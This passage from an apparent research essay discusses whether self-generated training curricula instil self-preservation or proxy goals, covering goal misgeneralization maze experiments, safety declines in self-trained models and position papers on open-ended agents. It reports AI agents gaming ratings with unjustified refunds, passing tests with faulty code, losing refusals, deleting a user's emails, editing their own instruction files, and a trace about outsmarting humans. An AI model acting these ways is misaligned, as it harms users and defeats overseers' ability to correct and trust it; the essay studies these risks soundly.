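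Comparing a curriculum's computation with evolution's 10⁴¹ therefore makes most sense for systems like POET and hide-and-seek, whose networks start untrained. For a language model that writes its own problems, using less computation than evolution is a weak reason to expect it to fail. If the model becomes very capable, that is also weak evidence that the curriculum could have produced intelligence without human text.

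### Whether evolution was lucky

All these estimates concern one successful run. Evolution may have failed to produce intelligence on a great many other planets, with nobody there to notice. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities: intelligence may evolve on most planets that have life, or it may need so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them produces it. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an observer-selection effect, in which the evidence we can see depends on our being here to see it.

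Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose only one of two possible universes is real, and each has a million planets with life. Intelligence evolves on every one of those planets in the easy universe and on only one in the hard universe. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. In either universe, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so our existence is no evidence for either. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a universe with more observers is more probable to begin with, and our existence favours the easy universe by a million to one.

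Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to the Self-Indication Assumption because it gives this answer with almost no evidence from the history of life. They find that under the main alternatives, intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve, though the evidence rules out many particular ways it could be hard. They conclude that human evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

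Luck would also raise the amount of computation needed. If evolution produces general intelligence on only one planet in a million, an engineer who reran it would need a million attempts on average, and the computation needed would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil reached a correction of up to this size by combining a model of how civilisations arise with an allowance for one long search being worth more than many short ones. He also gave a reason why no correction might be needed. In the model, the very unlikely steps are spread evenly through the history of life, and the latest was about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the past 10 million years, none of them required one of these unlikely steps.

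### Clever animals in other lineages

The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence in our own ancestry, but not in other lineages. Octopuses, crows and elephants can all solve problems, and much of their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Our last common ancestor with octopuses probably resembled a flatworm. If several lineages became clever after they split from ours, evolution seems able to produce that level of intelligence without much luck.

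Shulman tests this reply in a set of slides and finds that it leaves three possibilities open:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems.
- Reaching the level of a crow or chimpanzee is easy, but going from there to the human level takes great luck.
- The common ancestor happened to have an unusually good kind of nervous system, which all these animals inherited.

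The lucky-ancestor idea is hard to test on Earth because every intelligent animal we know of shares that ancestor. A separately evolved nervous system that also led to intelligence would count against the idea, but we would probably have to look on another planet to find one.

The fossil record doesn't rule out a lucky step between apes and humans, even though it shows brains growing over a long period as if selection were steadily improving them. *Computation complexity of AGI design* explains how both could be true. Suppose intelligence has an easy part, which selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which is extremely unlikely to appear. At first, the easy part works with a crude substitute for the hard part, and the two improve together. Then the hard part appears by luck and replaces the substitute, and selection goes on improving the rest. This is only a possible story, and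 it requires the luck to have come in the last few million years of a very long history.

Clever animals are therefore good evidence that evolution can turn simple nervous systems into ones that learn and solve problems, provided the common ancestor wasn't a fluke. They are much weaker evidence about the step to human intelligence. Pretraining may let developers avoid that step, since everything ever written was written after human intelligence evolved.

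### Which predictions depend on scale

The prediction that general capability will emerge depends most on scale, at least for learners that start untrained. Clune's existence proof is evolution, which used about 10⁴¹ operations, so it is much weaker evidence about a curriculum that uses a tiny fraction of that.

Using far less computation than evolution doesn't make a co-evolving curriculum weak. Cotra notes that training AlphaStar took about 10²³ operations, fewer than animal evolution used in one second. AlphaStar still became one of the best StarCraft players in the world. If computation were all that mattered, it should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. But its designers had given it a network suited to the game, records of human play and opponents trained to find its weaknesses. Animals in the sea 600 million years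 ago had no close counterpart to any of these.

Larger populations produced new behaviour more reliably in the ecological simulations, so a small world that stops producing novelty may have had too few organisms or too little time. But more computation wouldn't have kept the original POET producing novelty indefinitely, because its courses could vary in only a few ways. A shortage of computation can therefore plausibly explain why a simulation stalled only if its world still has something left to discover.

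The predictions about motives and goals depend much less on scale. A nematode with about 300 neurons moves towards food and away from harmful chemicals, so selection can produce simple forms of self-preservation without a large brain. Planning to avoid being switched off would require far more ability, but a learner could get that ability from pretraining. A proxy goal requires even less scale, since it can arise in a small network after a short training run.

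## Which goals self-generated curricula instil

A nematode moves away from harmful chemicals because worms that stayed near them left fewer descendants. Most learners in co-evolving curricula have no descendants, so training gives them something like the worm's aversion only if staying in operation increases their reward. The prediction about proxy goals depends instead on which tasks the learner encounters, and a task generator can change those.

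### Whether the loop rewards staying alive

Training can favour self-preservation by copying the agents that survive, as the ecological simulations did, or by ending an agent's reward when it dies.

Competition alone doesn't create pressure to survive or reproduce. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, but training doesn't remove the loser or copy the winner. Each network's task gets harder as the other improves, without any outside pressure towards self-interest. However, these networks are hard to train stably and use a fixed set of real images, so they are a limited model for an open-ended curriculum.

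Absolute Zero lacks this push too. Zhao and colleagues give the solver 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The attempt ends with the answer, so the solver has nothing to protect or save. It might seem to benefit from failing on purpose, since repeated failure would push the proposer towards easier puzzles. But the training algorithm scores each answer as:

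(reward for this answer − average reward for this role and type of puzzle) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards

Easier puzzles later on don't enter the formula, so a deliberate mistake gets a low score and becomes less likely.

| Curriculum | What success brings | Pressure to stay in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological simulation | Offspring | Direct, because an agent must live to reproduce |
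| Malthusian reinforcement learning | A larger group in later episodes | Direct, because unsuccessful groups shrink |
| Competition for food within an episode | Reward for as long as the agent lives | Direct, if death ends the reward |
| POET | Copies of the walker on other courses | Weak, because all a walker can do is walk without falling |
| Self-play at Go | Changes to the network | None, because the program plays again whoever wins |
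| Generative adversarial network | Changes to the network | None |
| Absolute Zero | Changes to the network | None |
| Long tasks for language-model agents | Changes to the network | Indirect, because a stopped program can't finish its task |

A designer can also accidentally reward caution in agents that neither compete nor reproduce. The walkers that Wang and colleagues trained directly on POET's hardest courses learned to stand still in front of obstacles, because they lost 100 points if they fell.

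The indirect pressure in the last row could matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that spends hours repairing software needs its program to keep running, and it may need disk space, passwords and computing time. If many tasks reward having these things, training could reinforce getting them, much as building towers and taking them down could both teach an agent to value levers. But most tasks give no extra reward for having more than enough, and an agent would learn to hoard only from a curriculum in which having more nearly always helps.

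### Two goals in one maze

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a small curriculum of this kind. In their Keys and Chests game, a mouse collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, which is the true goal. Ordinary training mazes have three keys and ten chests, so every key is useful. The test mazes have ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that has come to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it can use. The mouse has no rivals or offspring, so a learner can become acquisitive without any pressure to survive, although gathering too many keys falls far short of planning to gain power.

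Keys are a proxy goal in this game. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system competently pursues a proxy goal in situations where it differs from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated whether a generator could prevent this by searching for high regret, which is a large gap between the best achievable return and the learner's own.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. A mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese will do almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese. Only mazes with the cheese somewhere else, which they call distinguishing levels, can separate the two goals.

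They describe the problem with four numbers:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- β is their larger share in deployment, when people put the trained system to use.
- C is a shortfall. In each distinguishing level, some way of pursuing the proxy goal perfectly earns more than C less than the best achievable return.
- ε is the tolerance, meaning how far from the best possible result training may stop.

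Write V(π, M) for the average true return of a policy π on a mixture of levels M, and V*(M) for the best achievable average. Returns lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mixture. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both of these:

V(π, training) ≥ V*(training) − ε

V(π, deployment) < V*(deployment) − βC

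The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, with an adversary that chooses the mixture of levels on which the policy's regret is largest. Suppose training gets that largest regret within ε of its smallest achievable value:

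largest regret of π on any mixture ≤ smallest achievable value of that largest regret + ε

Then, for every deployment mixture made from levels the adversary could have chosen:

V(π, deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − ε

The deployment mixture is one of the adversary's options, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its maximum regret. The smallest achievable maximum regret is zero, because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level. The policy's loss on the deployment mixture is therefore at most ε.

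Suppose 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. For simplicity, suppose also that a mouse earns 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A corner-seeking mouse succeeds in 99% of training mazes, 1 percentage point below the best possible result, so ordinary training may stop there. If the cheese is always outside the corner in deployment, the mouse fails every time. A regret-maximizing adversary would show the mouse only distinguishing mazes, where its regret is 1, so training would have to continue.

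Raising the share of distinguishing levels makes ordinary training safer, but slowly. If the mouse is perfect elsewhere, a 2% tolerance allows it to fail in a fraction 0.02 ÷ α of the distinguishing mazes:

| Training method | Share of distinguishing mazes | Highest failure rate allowed in those mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | 1% | 100% |
| Fixed sampling | 5% | 40% |
| Fixed sampling | 10% | 20% |
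| Minimax regret | Any, if the adversary can produce them | 2% |

### What happened in the mazes

The first theorem shows only that ordinary training may accept a mouse with the wrong goal, but a network might still find the right one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games: the cheese in the corner, Keys and Chests, and a maze in which the cheese usually sits on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for dishes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with nothing else. They tested each network on 256 distinguishing levels.

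They compared fixed sampling with two regret-based methods: a version of Prioritized Level Replay, which can only repeat levels from the ordinary sample, and ACCEL, which can also edit them. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each method ran with two measures of regret:

estimated regret = highest return so far on this level − current average return

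exact regret = best achievable return, calculated by a separate program − current average return

With fixed sampling, networks learned the wrong goal in the corner game and in Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The networks that learned the wrong goal still did well on ordinary levels and earned high returns for the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn. Training for much longer made fixed sampling only slightly more reliable in the dish game.

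The regret-based methods mostly did better. In the corner game, all of them led to the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. They worked by choosing distinguishing levels far more often than the ordinary sample did. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share above zero, even one in 100,000. In further experiments with edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the problem even when the original sample contained no distinguishing levels.

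Estimated regret was less reliable, and in Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than fixed sampling. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels of that game, so a mouse seldom opens many of them by chance. The highest return so far therefore stays low, which keeps estimated regret low even when the mouse has more to learn. ACCEL's ability to edit levels then became a disadvantage, because it let ACCEL follow the misleading estimates further than Prioritized Level Replay could.

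Other scores could have the same weakness. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its success rate p is zero in any maze where the cheese is somewhere else. Learnability, p(1−p), is then zero, and so is the reward that an Absolute Zero proposer would get. Both scores give the maze that would expose the wrong goal the same value as an impossible maze. They might still help early in training, when the mouse wanders and sometimes finds the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. Many generators for language models use scores based on success rates, so this would be useful to test.

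An adversary that minimizes the learner's return isn't a good substitute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this objective can also permit the wrong goal if even the best possible return is low on some levels. The adversary can choose those levels, where every mouse does badly, so training does little to select for the mouse that wants cheese.

### When an adversary can find the wrong goal

The guarantee holds only if the reward is correct in the rare cases where the goals lead to different behaviour. If the program scoring the mazes rewarded reaching the corner regardless of where the cheese was, an adversary would find no regret in a corner-seeking mouse, and would train a cheese-seeking mouse to seek the corner instead.

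For a coding agent, the intended goal might be working software and the proxy goal passing the tests. The agent can achieve the proxy goal without the intended one when the tests miss a fault. If the verifier consists of those same tests, the agent gets the maximum score for faulty software, so its measured regret is zero. A better search for hard tasks won't help until someone improves the verifier.

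It must also be possible to create the distinguishing cases in training. Moving a piece of cheese is easy, but it is much harder to create a convincing training task in which people can no longer switch the system off. That may be exactly where a system that only pretended to be helpful would behave differently. The guarantee covers new mixtures of the levels the adversary could choose, but not other kinds of situation.

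Two further assumptions are easier to relax. If the learner sees only part of the level, the guarantee weakens by the smallest worst-case regret that a single policy can achieve with that limited view. If the adversary finds mixtures only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far off they are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the method should work better as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding rare situations where the learner fails. They also acknowledge the danger that training could improve a system's abilities without correcting its goal, so that it pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Their optimism seems reasonable for errors that the reward can detect, but a stronger adversary paired with a flawed verifier could make matters worse.

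Natural selection shaped our ancestors under whatever conditions existed, and nobody was searching for situations in which satisfying human drives doesn't lead to reproduction. Reliable contraception has made such situations common for only a few generations.

Other species sometimes exploit such gaps. A cuckoo chick begs with a wide-open mouth, and the host bird feeds it, although this doesn't help the host's own descendants. Some host species have evolved to recognise and throw out cuckoo eggs, so selection can correct a drive when a parasite repeatedly exploits its weakness. But a parasite exploits only gaps that benefit its own offspring, while a regret-maximizing generator searches for any gap it can score.

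Human proxy goals are therefore weak evidence about the goals of a learner whose task generator measures regret accurately and can produce the important cases. They are better evidence about a learner trained on a fixed mixture of tasks, or on a curriculum whose score leaves out tasks the learner always fails.

### Safety tests of self-trained language models

It is harder to tell what a language model is pursuing than whether a mouse runs to the corner. Researchers have instead measured something simpler, whether models still refuse harmful requests after training on tasks they generated themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results, and they tested three systems that change a model's parameters:

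- Absolute Zero, with Qwen2.5 models of seven and 14 billion parameters
- AgentGen, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learns from planning tasks in environments that a language model has written
- SEAgent, in which a curriculum generator sets a computer-using agent harder tasks as its abilities improve

The tests included HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software. Every Absolute Zero and AgentGen model became less safe on the tests it took. Shao and colleagues also repeated Absolute Zero's training on two seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. SEAgent became less safe in most categories of risk. It had refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, but after training it carried out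 the instructions and clicked on the sites.

The Absolute Zero results are hard to interpret because the models started as base and coding models, without the full training that turns a model into a careful assistant. A base model may respond to a harmful request with rambling text that a judge counts as safe, so a model that has learned to answer properly would look less safe by comparison. This explanation fits the coding models less well, because they also became less likely to refuse requests for malicious software. AgentGen is stronger evidence of lost safety training, because its Llama model had already been trained as an assistant.

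Comparing the model before and after training also can't show that the self-generated tasks caused the decline. Earlier researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it. To isolate the effect of a self-generated curriculum, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model for just as long on similar puzzles written by people.

Shao and colleagues saw the decline even when the self-generated tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. They suspect that safety training is shallow and that later training easily wears it away. Similarly, fish that live in dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, partly because blindness no longer reduces their chances of survival. A curriculum of programming puzzles never tests whether a model refuses to write malware, so nothing in it maintains that behaviour, and the model can lose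 it without acquiring a new goal.

Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Including safety tasks throughout the curriculum might work better, since training would keep rewarding refusals, but somebody would have to make sure the generator's own tasks didn't crowd them out.

An agent can also become less safe while its model stays the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent write down strategies from its earlier work and consult them later. Separately, they let a program search for the best way to organize several calls to a model on coding tasks. They tested both systems on requests for malicious software:

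| What changed | Refusals before → after | Attack success rate before → after | Refusals with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past strategies | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% | 66.9% |
| Organization of model calls | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% | 13.1% |

The second system ended up generating three answers and choosing among them, an arrangement the program had selected because it solved ordinary coding problems well. When the request was harmful, the system tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. Both remedies were short instructions, one for the agent to treat its memories only as references and the other for the system to consider safety when it combined answers.

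Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a proxy goal. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent built on a Qwen model kept records of its actions and the ratings it received. It behaved well until somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings, and its behaviour suddenly became much less safe. The tasks came from simulated users rather than from a generator that adapted to the agent, so this wasn't a co-evolving curriculum. But after a single incident, the agent did adopt something that had accompanied success, as the theory of proxy goals predicts.

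The best-known worrying example from Absolute Zero is much weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model with eight billion parameters occasionally produced disturbing reasoning during training, and they print one example, labelled an "uh-oh moment". In a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, alapmi quotes the model's stated aim to "outsmart … intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The solver's reward depended only on correct answers in the right format, although the quote sounds like a wish for power. Human writing includes many stories about machines that outwit people, and a model trained on it can imitate them without having acquired a lasting goal. We can't tell from one trace whether such reasoning became more common with training or affected anything the model did.

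### Whether values emerge from the process

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents, partly because such systems have no fixed, explicit objective. They say a better reward function alone can't make these systems safe, because the systems' values can change over time and "emerge from system dynamics". They compare this with evolution, which favoured genetic fitness but left humans wanting things like sugar.

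Most current systems don't fit the first part of this description. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed, external standard. Absolute Zero, for instance, always rewards its solver for correct answers. The paper warns that its collection is only a sample and that outsiders see only what AI companies publish, so more open-ended systems may exist inside those companies. The ecological simulations described earlier have no reward, but their agents still spread only if they survive and reproduce, so a system can have a consistent selection criterion even if nobody wrote down an objective.

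The claim that values emerge from the process has better support if it means only that the reward doesn't fully determine what a learner will pursue. The maze experiments are a good test of this because Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the reward for cheese the same and changed how they chose the mazes. Some mice learned to seek the cheese and others the corner, a difference no one could have predicted from the reward function alone.

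The same experiments are evidence against the stronger claim that values arise from complicated dynamics that nobody can control. The researchers could predict which proxy goal might appear, and they could usually prevent it by choosing mazes with high regret. But they knew both goals and worked in tiny worlds. With a language model, developers may not know which proxy goals to look for, and a generator that finds them automatically would need a reliable verifier.

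Sheth and colleagues also cite incidents involving OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. In one, the agent's software shortened its record of a long task and dropped an instruction to ask before acting, and the agent then began deleting its user's emails. This failure doesn't require any change in values, since the agent no longer had the instruction. In another reported case, an agent set up a nightly job to add new instructions to the file that guided its behaviour, and people noticed the resulting drift only two weeks later. That comes closer to their claim, because the agent changed what would guide it later. Neither incident was a controlled experiment, so they can't show how often such drift occurs or what kind of training makes it likely.

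A process that can produce bad values might also produce good ones. Sheth and colleagues discuss the view that cooperation could arise among many agents without anyone imposing it. They reply that coordination isn't the same as safety, and that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a longer, less restricted one. The reply is sound, but harmful behaviour observed in a short experiment may not last either.

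Their most practical point is about timing. They describe a system that passes an alignment test at one time and fails later:

expected misalignment at time t₁ ≤ ε, but expected misalignment at a later time t₂ > ε

They acknowledge that this doesn't follow from a system being open-ended. Something has to make the later behaviour worse, as happened in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The Absolute Zero models declined gradually, so a developer who tested them every few steps could have seen the trend and stopped. But the customer-service agent looked stable for 50 rounds and became unsafe within the next ten, so even frequent testing would have caught the problem only after it had begun.
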